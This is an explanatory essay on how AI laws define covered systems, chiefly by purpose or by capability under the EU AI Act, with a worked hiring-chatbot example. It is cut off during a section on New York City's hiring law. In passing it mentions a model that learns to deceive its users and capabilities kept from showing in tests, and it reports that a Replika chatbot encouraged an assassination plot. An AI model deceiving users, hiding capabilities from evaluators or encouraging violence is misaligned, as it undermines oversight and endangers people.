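# Purpose-based and capability-based definitions in AI rules, and how system design avoids them

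## What a definition does in an AI rule

The definitions in a law on artificial intelligence (AI) determine which products its duties apply to. Lawmakers can define the covered systems by their use, by what they can do, or by a proxy for capability that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used to build them. A company that wants to avoid the duties can sometimes redesign its product so that it no longer fits the definition.

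Suppose a company sells a face-matching engine. The engine turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match if that list is close enough to another. A phone maker uses it to unlock a phone for its owner, a stadium uses it to let in ticket holders, and a police force connects it to street cameras to compare every passer-by with a watchlist. The engine does the same calculation in all three cases. Few people would want the phone to go through the same checks as the street cameras, and many would disagree about the stadium. A lawmaker must either distinguish these uses by something other than the calculation or accept one rule for all of them.

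Whoever writes the definition makes two choices. One is the trigger, the fact that brings a system under the rule, such as a stated use, a test score or an amount of computation. The other is the unit of classification, which may be a component, a model, a whole system, a chip or a company.

### Triggers

A purpose-based definition covers a system because of its intended or actual use. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces among the practices banned by the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Remote biometric identification means identifying people from their faces or other bodily features without their active involvement. The street cameras fall under this ban unless an exception applies. The phone does not, because its owner holds it up to confirm who she is.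 The stadium is not doing police work, so the ban does not cover it, but its system may still be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, depending on how it compares faces and whether visitors take an active part.

Under the Act, a system's category depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence that decides the system's category.

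A capability-based definition covers a system because of what it can do, regardless of its use. For face matching, such a rule might cover every engine that can pick one person out of a million stored faces, and the same duties would then apply to the phone and the street cameras. The EU applies the idea to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, such a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under this wording, the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that meets it one year may not meet it two years later.

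Capabilities are hard to measure, which helps explain why the same article contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for them. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Regulators can count operations without first settling arguments over which benchmark to use. But the count can become a less accurate indicator of capability, and the article obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a different proxy, 45 million monthly users, to identify very large platforms. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal AI definitions, describes both thresholds as ways to catch particular large companies. Neither would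 do much about face matching. A face-matching engine takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train, so a compute threshold would miss even the one used for the police watchlist.

These triggers sit within the wider definition of AI itself, which drafters have also struggled to write. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third offer no definition. In 2017, New York City's council set up a task force to examine the city's use of algorithms, but it stalled over the scope of "automated decision systems" after a city agency objected that the draft might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, according to O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, the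 task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should have oversight.

A definition can also be too narrow. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, UK regulators used an algorithm to derive school grades, and the outcry over bias led senior civil servants to resign. The algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, so a definition written around modern machine learning would have missed it. Definitions that list abilities can become outdated. An early definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many laws copy, mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions, which arguably left out software that generates images or text. The OECD later updated it. Adams and colleagues point out that the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed US law that covers automated systems based on the decisions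 they affect, did not need a similar update when chatbots arrived.

### Models and systems

The choice of unit gets less attention than the choice of trigger, though companies have noticed it. Clearview AI, a US company, built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its matching algorithm was a neutral tool because it was separate from the database of face data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how much can depend on where one component ends and another begins. Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences between privacy laws explain most of that split, so the case is good evidence that a company will try the argument but doesn't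 do much to show that it works.

Researchers looking for a usable boundary between an AI model and an AI system screened 896 academic records and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most official definitions back to the OECD, which had itself drawn on a standard AI textbook. In the OECD's 2019 text, a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, something like a map. By 2024 the OECD was using the word for the component that turns inputs into outputs, and for several other things. The inconsistency did little harm in a non-binding document. It matters more in the EU AI Act, which takes its wording for an AI system largely from the OECD and puts different duties on providers of models and providers of systems.

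Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and their architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. To decide whether something belongs to the model, they check whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. By this test, a chatbot's weights belong to the model, but its standing instructions, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and a database from which it retrieves documents do not. A small adapter trained and attached to an existing model also belongs to the model, because it contains trained parameters and has no use on its own. This agrees with recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which a model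 needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Under this test, nearly everything that distinguishes the face-matching engine's use on a phone from its use on the street lies outside the model: the camera, the stored faces, the score at which the software declares a match, and the screen on which an officer reads a name. A rule can therefore separate the two uses if it classifies the system, but not if it classifies the model. Someone then has to decide what the system includes, and a vendor that supplies the engine and the face database under separate contracts has an interest in that decision.

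The test has gaps. The filters that block unwanted chatbot responses are often trained networks. Sun and colleagues allow at one point that such a filter may belong to the model, but when they discuss the Act, they treat filters only as parts of the system. Treating a trained filter as a second model inside the same system would probably remove the difficulty. Their working definitions are also designed to fit only neural networks, and they leave open how much change turns one model into a new one. Companies often sell a bare model together with filters and standing instructions and call the bundle a "model". Sun and colleagues are firmer on this point, holding that the label changes nothing and that whoever offers a product that clearly contains a model keeps a model provider's duties.

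The unit a rule defines also affects who answers for a failure and how far a remedy reaches. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the app rather than the underlying model because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, which then powered it, and let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service but probably didn't remove what the model had learned from the data.

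### The categories of the EU AI Act

The Act regulates both AI systems, by the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The strictest category for systems is prohibited practices. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest prohibition covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes it as two new paragraphs in the Act's list of bans. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

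High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. A system is high-risk if it forms part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or has a listed sensitive use, such as sorting job applications. The requirements apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems in the tier below have only transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate the large remainder.

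Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, such as notifying the Commission and meeting cybersecurity requirements. More than one category can apply to the same product. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a systemic-risk model sells a high-risk system, and the model's developer keeps its own obligations.

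### Avoidance by design

Every boundary in this scheme gives companies a reason to stay on its cheaper side. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. The largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company may be able to avoid both without breaking the law by restructuring its product so that it falls outside a definition while doing much the same thing. This is avoidance by design, which Yew and colleagues call "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion.

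They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm, for instance because it costs less than compliance. The first condition excludes ordinary evasion, such as falsifying documents, and the third excludes tricks that no firm would bother with.

Disputes will arise over intent. The Act has several stated aims, including protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation and keeping a level playing field for smaller firms, and Yew and colleagues' test covers conduct that defeats its intent "in one way or another". Under that test, even a large firm that gives a model away to weaken its competitors can qualify. A narrower test, based on whether people end up with less protection than lawmakers intended, would exclude some of their examples but be easier for a regulator to apply.

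Under either version, a genuine improvement does not count as avoidance. If the stadium scraps its central database and checks each visitor against a photograph stored on that visitor's own ticket, the system may leave a regulated category, but it also loses the ability to pick strangers out of a crowd. That loss is the result the rule was meant to produce. If the street-camera vendor keeps the search, adds an officer who clicks "confirm" on every match, and argues that the software only gives advice, people on the street are as identifiable as before.

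Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a firm escapes. In the scope tier, a firm arranges its product so that the Act does not apply. They cite seed producers who responded to EU regulation of genetically modified organisms by using radiation and chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified". In the exemptions tier, a firm fits itself into one of the Act's exemptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. Japan similarly killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules. In the categories tier, a firm remains subject to the Act but gets into a category with lighter requirements. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car, and so faced less burdensome US requirements.

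All of this happened under other laws, and the seed case is debatable, since Yew and colleagues say only that it "perhaps" went against the intent of the rules. They acknowledge that there is so far little documentation of avoision under the AI Act itself. No court had interpreted the Act when they wrote, and some of their strategies could fail in court, as the experimental-use defence in US patent law did for several defendants who had used it to cover revenue-raising work. They also acknowledge that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. The limited documentation is weak evidence about how common avoidance will become, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, so companies have had less reason to design around them.

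Because there are so few cases, much of the discussion consists of plausible stories, and readers can easily mistake a hypothetical for something a company has done. Any example of avoidance should therefore be labeled as documented, if somebody did it, or hypothetical, if somebody only worked out that it might succeed. Clearview's argument about its algorithm and its database is documented, while the officer who clicks "confirm" is hypothetical.

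## Choosing between purpose and capability

Most of the argument over triggers is about whether to regulate the uses of AI or the technology itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats this question as central to policy on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Purpose-based definitions belong on the "use" side, while the "technology" side includes capability triggers, proxies and rules about how a product is built. Many familiar objections to regulating technology apply to proxies and rules about building methods, yet people often raise them against capability triggers as well.

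### The case for purpose

The same language model can rank job applicants, write a children's story, draft a contract and repair a program. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like these to argue that lawmakers should generally regulate applications and their consequences. Hiring raises the risk of discrimination, a children's story raises questions of copyright and suitable content, drafting a contract can expose a client's secrets, and generated code can contain security flaws. A rule for the whole model can't be tailored to these differences, so regulators have to rely on technical properties such as size and training compute, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for most of the harms.

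The view also has commercial backers. Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable for it. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* lists the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who would regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology. Most US state legislators already seem to take this approach. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a review of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most of them do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

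A purpose-based definition leaves out general tools and lets existing authorities enforce the rules. For years before ChatGPT, regulators applied the rules of their own sectors to automated decisions about jobs, credit, housing and public benefits. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the Act's notion of intended purpose to European product safety law. Under that law, geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders lay under roads and in dams, must meet different standards depending on whether the manufacturer intends them for roads or dams.

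Providers could avoid a purpose-based definition because they write the purpose themselves. For example, a vendor could sell a CV ranker as a "document sorting tool" and never mention hiring. The Act partly addresses this: anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that a school teacher who starts evaluating students with a language model becomes a provider under this rule, and so must run a risk management system and write technical documentation. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues find it unclear whether the teacher or the school would have those duties. Either way, the duties would fall on somebody who cannot inspect the training data, while the company that can inspect it has only its general duties as a model provider.

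Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on how a system is actually used, regardless of its documented purpose. Relabelling a system would then be pointless, but the rule would cover many more people. Texas legislators considered such a bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so loosely that an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. A closed list of named tasks would cover less, although the EU's list includes placing targeted job advertisements.

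The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued more broadly that rules on use mean checking on everybody, whereas a lab can handle rules on technology by itself and leave its users free. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a reply in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, called this a serious misunderstanding. Ball's later paper with Ramakrishnan comes much closer to Mowshowitz's view and describes use-based rules as often much more onerous than rules on models.

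A system's purpose also predicts harm less well when the system writes text than when it scores people. US lawyers filed briefs citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT, and a radio host sued OpenAI over ChatGPT output that accused him of embezzlement. Boine uses both examples to show that harm can arise outside the decisions the Act's list covers. The list includes tools that help judges interpret the law, but not tools that help lawyers draft court filings.

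### The case for capability

Researchers once took an open-source drug discovery model, reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules, and generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Boine and Rolnick cite the experiment as an example of harm unrelated to biased data. It is also a strong argument for rules that apply based on what a system can do. The model was intended for medicine, and a regulator reading its instructions would have had no warning, because the danger came from a kind of user its makers did not have in mind.

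President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used a definition that fits such cases. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The full wording, which Lenhart and colleagues reproduce, also required tens of billions of parameters, so the definition did not rely on capability alone.

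Defenders of capability triggers also argue that rules on use can come too late. Once a model's weights have been published, or leaked, as happened with Meta's Llama, anyone can copy and change them, and regulators enforcing a rule on use have to find each person who does. Some harms also can't be repaired. Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate uses, but they accept this argument for catastrophic risks. They compare the problem to nuclear safety, where the rules control access to materials and how plants are run because compensation after a meltdown would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers arise during training. If a model has learned to deceive, the businesses that use it are unlikely to detect this, and they may be its victims.

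A capability trigger also prevents companies from escaping a rule by relabelling a product. A face-matching engine that can pick a stranger out of a crowd can still do so when it is sold as a ticketing aid. Wang and colleagues appear to claim the opposite, that rules tied to technology invite evasion, and they too cite the seed producers who avoided the EU's rules on genetic modification by changing their method. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations". But the EU had regulated a method of making seeds, and a rule about the resulting crop could have covered both methods. To escape a true capability trigger, a company has to make a less capable product or keep the capability from showing up in tests.

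Supporters of capability-based definitions tend to use proxies when they write laws. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced and the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", but it used training compute to determine which models to cover.

One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that general models are harder to measure than narrow ones. To test a CV ranker, an evaluator holds back applications with known outcomes and compares the ranker's answers with those outcomes. The evaluator knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and somebody else can repeat the test. A general model has no single task, so evaluators use benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, whose results are a poor guide to how the model will do on a particular job. Fine-tuning or a different prompt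 can also change the model's behaviour after the test. A related objection, published in Fortune (2026), is that no regulator can predict what a system will do with a tool that does not yet exist when the system is certified.

That objection is strong against certifying a model as safe, which would require testers to anticipate every dangerous use. It is weaker against a trigger, because one dangerous ability is enough to bring the model under the rule. But if testers find none, they may only have asked the wrong questions.

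Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties brought a model under the law, companies would have a reason not to investigate or disclose them, at a time when the public depends on those companies for most of what it knows about AI models. They also doubt that experts agree on which properties are dangerous enough to count. They propose covering large AI companies based on their spending instead. Their warning about incentives seems right for any rule that relies on a developer's own tests, but the problem seems less serious if an outside body runs the tests.

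The same capability can serve good and bad purposes. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic can help a chemist avoid them or a poisoner find them, so a capability-based rule that covers the poisoner's model will also cover the chemist's. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. Having to notify an authority and protect the model's weights would be a small burden for a vaccine laboratory, but a long wait for a licence could delay useful drugs.

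### From one trigger to two in the AI Act

The European Commission set out a purpose-based approach in a February 2020 White Paper, four months before OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) kept that approach and sorted the risks of specific uses of AI into four levels. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices steered the outcome even after the technology had changed.

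In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, warned in the public consultation that the draft AI Act did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk (2026), the institute's head of European policy, recounts this in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, changed its position twice. In its draft of November 2021, it reasoned that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, so selling one should trigger no duties. Anyone who used such a system for a high-risk task would become its provider. In May 2022 the Council instead put most of the high-risk duties on the original providers, unless they had excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that companies could simply exclude these uses, since the list was short and specific. In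 November 2022 the Council settled on a text that kept some of the duties but left the details to a later act, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and describes EU legislators as surprised. Uuk says the flaw was already known and ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore, contrary to the story that the chatbot exposed it.

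The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, adding separate duties for foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, achieve "appropriate" levels of predictability and register the model. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the Parliament entered the final negotiations wanting public disclosures about every foundation model, while the Council preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities. The compromise of December 2023 set the two levels of duties that providers of general-purpose models now have, and it became law in 2024 alongside the rules on high-risk uses.

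The rules on general-purpose models were added later but took effect first. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, while the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave more time and left the burden of those duties largely unchanged.

During the negotiations, Boine and Rolnick compared the additions to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They objected that the high-risk duties assume a purpose exists before the system does. A provider must deal with foreseeable risks during design and use data that suit the people on whom the system will be used. A chatbot maker cannot know whether schools, courts or recruiters will adopt its product, and it cannot build a separate version for each without giving up the generality that makes the product useful. They predicted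 that some users would ignore the rules, others would avoid general-purpose tools for sensitive work, and the rest would try to comply, although many of these would be local public bodies without the money or access to do so.

Boine makes the same criticism of the final Act and adds that many writing assistants, creative tools and AI companions fall outside the strictest duties under both the purpose-based and capability-based rules, because they have no listed use and run on models below the compute threshold for systemic risk.

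The dates support Uuk on one point, since the Council was discussing general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT appeared. But they don't rebut Boine's criticism, because the negotiators added a second set of rules without rewriting the high-risk duties for systems that have no fixed purpose. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the original draft, has also criticized how the law was made. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him as saying in September 2025 that solid laws do not come out of alarmism and time pressure.

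### Four systems under two rules

Two simplified rules show how purpose-based and capability-based definitions differ. The purpose rule covers any system that its provider intends for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring. The capability rule covers any model that either performs near the frontier on a wide range of tasks or can help design dangerous biological agents.

| System | Purpose rule | Capability rule |
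|---|---|---|
| CV ranker sold to employers | Correctly covers it | Wrongly misses it, because ranking CVs takes little ability |
| Leading chatbot that a recruiter uses to rank CVs | Wrongly misses it, because the provider does not mention hiring | Covers it, along with all its harmless uses, for reasons unrelated to job applicants |
| Protein-design model | Wrongly misses it, because drug research is not a listed use | Covers the dangerous work, but also catches harmless vaccine research |
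| Spam filter | Correctly leaves it out | Correctly leaves it out |

A drafter could lower the capability threshold until the rule covered the CV ranker, but the rule would then also cover anything else that sorts documents by learned criteria, including the spam filter. The two programs do much the same thing and differ only in the consequences of a mistake.

Under the EU AI Act, the chatbot's developer has the duties of a model provider, and the recruiter's employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, unless one of the exceptions in Article 6 applies. But the duties that protect applicants fall on the employer, who knows less about the model than the developer does.

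The protein-design model probably falls outside the strict parts of the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Protein sequences are none of these. Lenhart and colleagues note that the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, but these depend on whether a model can do a wide range of tasks, and this model is dangerous because it does one task well.

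### Conditions for each trigger

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, advises lawmakers to decide which harm to address before deciding how to regulate. Wang and colleagues go further and set three conditions for any trigger based on technical properties: rules on use must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its costs. For the last condition, they cite facial recognition, which some US state and local governments have banned because they judged that no benefit justifies the threat to privacy.

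Whether rules on use are impractical depends partly on how difficult the forbidden act is, which the text of a law seldom mentions. Wang and colleagues observe that many laws work only because of that difficulty. Rules against biological weapons, for example, control dangerous materials and laboratories, but they also rely on attackers needing years of training. AI could weaken such obstacles by combining several steps into one, finding recipes that use uncontrolled ingredients, or making the work faster and cheaper. Wang and colleagues propose that regulators list the obstacles at each stage, identify the laws that depend on them, and ask which obstacles AI removes. A chatbot that explains the biology leaves much of the protection in place if a law controls access to pathogens, but it may defeat a law that relies on deleting methods from published papers.

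Police officers could always look at passers-by, but people kept some anonymity because no officer can remember a million faces. Face matching on street cameras removes that limit without anybody breaking an existing rule. Lawmakers can restore the limit by regulating how the police use face matching, since the police are a known user whom courts can supervise. Regulating use would not work for a model that helps strangers make toxins, because no authority knows who they are.

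A purpose-based definition works better than a capability-based one when the harm occurs at a recognisable point of use, the user is easy to find, and the injured person can complain in time to get a remedy. Hiring, lending and exam marking fit these conditions well. The definition should cover how a system is actually used as well as how its provider describes it, but drafters must then specify which duties stay with the company that built the model.

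A capability trigger works better than a purpose trigger when the provider doesn't know the likely wrongdoer, the harm is hard to undo, and testers can measure the ability well enough to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Biological design meets the first two conditions but is probably weaker on the third. A capability trigger is also easier to justify when it covers few models and imposes light duties, because mistakes then do less harm.

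AI companions show why lawmakers should identify the harm before choosing a trigger. In 2021 a man set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a Replika chatbot encouraged his plan. A capability trigger set near the frontier would be a poor fit, because a chatbot does not have to be especially capable to encourage someone. The harm arises in the product's normal use, with a user the company knows, so a purpose trigger would suit it better if lawmakers added companionship to the list of covered purposes.

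## Writing and applying a purpose-based definition

Hiring software is a standard case for a purpose-based definition, and lawmakers have defined it in two ways. The EU AI Act covers systems based on what the provider intends them to do. A New York City law and a new Colorado law cover tools based on how much they contribute to a decision about a person. To avoid the EU Act, a company has to change its product or how it describes the product, while a New York employer can avoid the city's law by changing how recruiters use the same software.

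### Intended purpose under the AI Act

A provider classifies a product under the Act by asking whether it is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, whether that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, whether an exemption applies, and whether the system profiles people, which rules out the exemption. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In early December it did not appear to have adopted one. The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

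Most software that learns from data meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But a hand-written formula that ranks applicants by giving them a point for each year of experience probably falls outside the Act because it infers nothing.

The provider has to assess a system's intended purpose before the system goes on sale, so a system can be high-risk before anybody has used it. Article 3(12) takes the intended purpose from the provider's own materials. The Act deals separately with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use that the provider did not intend but could have predicted.

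The Commission's draft makes it harder for providers to exploit their control over the description. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban on hiring uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising or examples promote them. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

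On this reading, the maker of a general chatbot cannot avoid the high-risk category just by never mentioning recruitment. A provider could challenge that in court, because the Act refers to the use "specified" in the provider's materials, whereas the draft bases a system's purpose partly on what it can do. This brings a capability test into a purpose-based definition.

The draft also leaves providers a simpler way to avoid the definition. A provider that excludes hiring in every document apparently keeps it out of the product's intended purpose, even if the provider suspects that recruiters use the product for hiring anyway. Boine and Rolnick foresaw such exclusions, which the draft would make more thorough but not prevent.

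### Listed uses and exemptions

Annex III of the Act names eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration, but only specific uses within each area are high-risk. Some of the distinctions are narrow. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that scores only companies is not, even if the owner personally backs the loan. The law-enforcement entries do not cover an accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering when EU law requires the firm to detect it, because the firm is acting for itself and not for the police.

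A provider whose system has a listed use can still avoid the high-risk category through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. Scoring documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful", does not.
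- **It improves the result of finished human work.** The system may polish a text or flag contradictions in it, but it may not replace the result with a substantially different one.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A program may point out that a teacher has graded inconsistently, but only after the teacher has finished, and a person must properly review the finding before any grade changes.
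- **It prepares for an assessment.** The system may find the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits claim, but it may not recommend what to do about that claim.

The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They also do not exempt a harmless module if the larger system it belongs to influences the decision.

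A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do a job well is. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks recruitment decisions for departures from past patterns could qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters. In hiring, the exemptions can therefore cover tools that handle paperwork, but very few that judge applicants.

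Adding a person to the process, such as an officer who clicks "confirm" on every match, does not change the classification, because it does not change what the system is for. The person's role can serve as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

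A provider that claims an exemption must assess its own system, record its reasons before the system goes on sale, and register the system in an EU database. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the July 2026 amendments to the Act kept the registration duty but simplified the information required. National authorities can ask for the assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

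### A chatbot that ranks applicants

Suppose a company sells an assistant built on a large language model. Its terms of service forbid using it for hiring, but its sales page shows a recruiter uploading 200 CVs and getting back a ranked shortlist.

The assistant is an AI system because it infers its ranking from the documents. Under the Commission's draft, the sales page outweighs the terms of service, so the assistant's purpose includes hiring, which is a listed use. None of the exemptions fits. Ranking is more than a procedural task, judging a particular applicant is more than preparation, and the assistant is not improving or checking work a recruiter has already finished. The assistant is therefore high-risk, and would be even if an exemption did fit, because it profiles the applicants.

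The company could respond in several ways, with different results:

- It could require a recruiter to approve each shortlist. The assistant would still be high-risk.
- It could delete the example and advertise the assistant "for every task in your business". Under the draft, the purpose would probably still include hiring.
- It could delete the example and exclude hiring in all its materials. The assistant would probably leave the category although the software had not changed, and an employer who used it to rank applicants would probably take on the provider's duties.
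- It could limit the product to converting CVs into a standard format and filing them by vacancy. The procedural exemption would probably apply, and the assistant would no longer rank anyone.

A company that excludes hiring throughout its documents may have sincerely decided to leave that market, or may want to keep recruiters as customers without taking on the duties. The documents would look the same either way. Better evidence would be whether the company also made the assistant refuse to rank applicants, or kept selling it to recruitment agencies.

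### Backstops to the provider's description

The Digital Omnibus added two provisions that rely less on the provider's description, both shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. One bans systems intended to generate intimate images without consent. It also bans systems whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Calling a "nudification" app a photo editor therefore does not exempt it from the ban.

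The other provision covers AI in regulated products. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation no longer count as safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one.

The Act has no similar backstop for hiring, and one would be difficult to write. Nearly every capable chatbot can rank CVs, so a rule based on foreseeable results would cover them all unless providers trained them to refuse. A chatbot that refused to compare applicants might also refuse to summarise a CV for the person who wrote it. Such a backstop is better suited to an output that is almost never legitimate than to hiring, which is legal and common.

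### The high-risk timetable

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In its recitals, the European Union says that delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared and the others were still in development.

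The Act required the Commission to issue the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as a key reason the Omnibus moved so quickly. More than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

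Companies also have a reason to launch early, because the Act covers systems put on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep a CV ranker outside the Act by selling it before the cut-off and not redesigning it significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### New York City's Local Law 144

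New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

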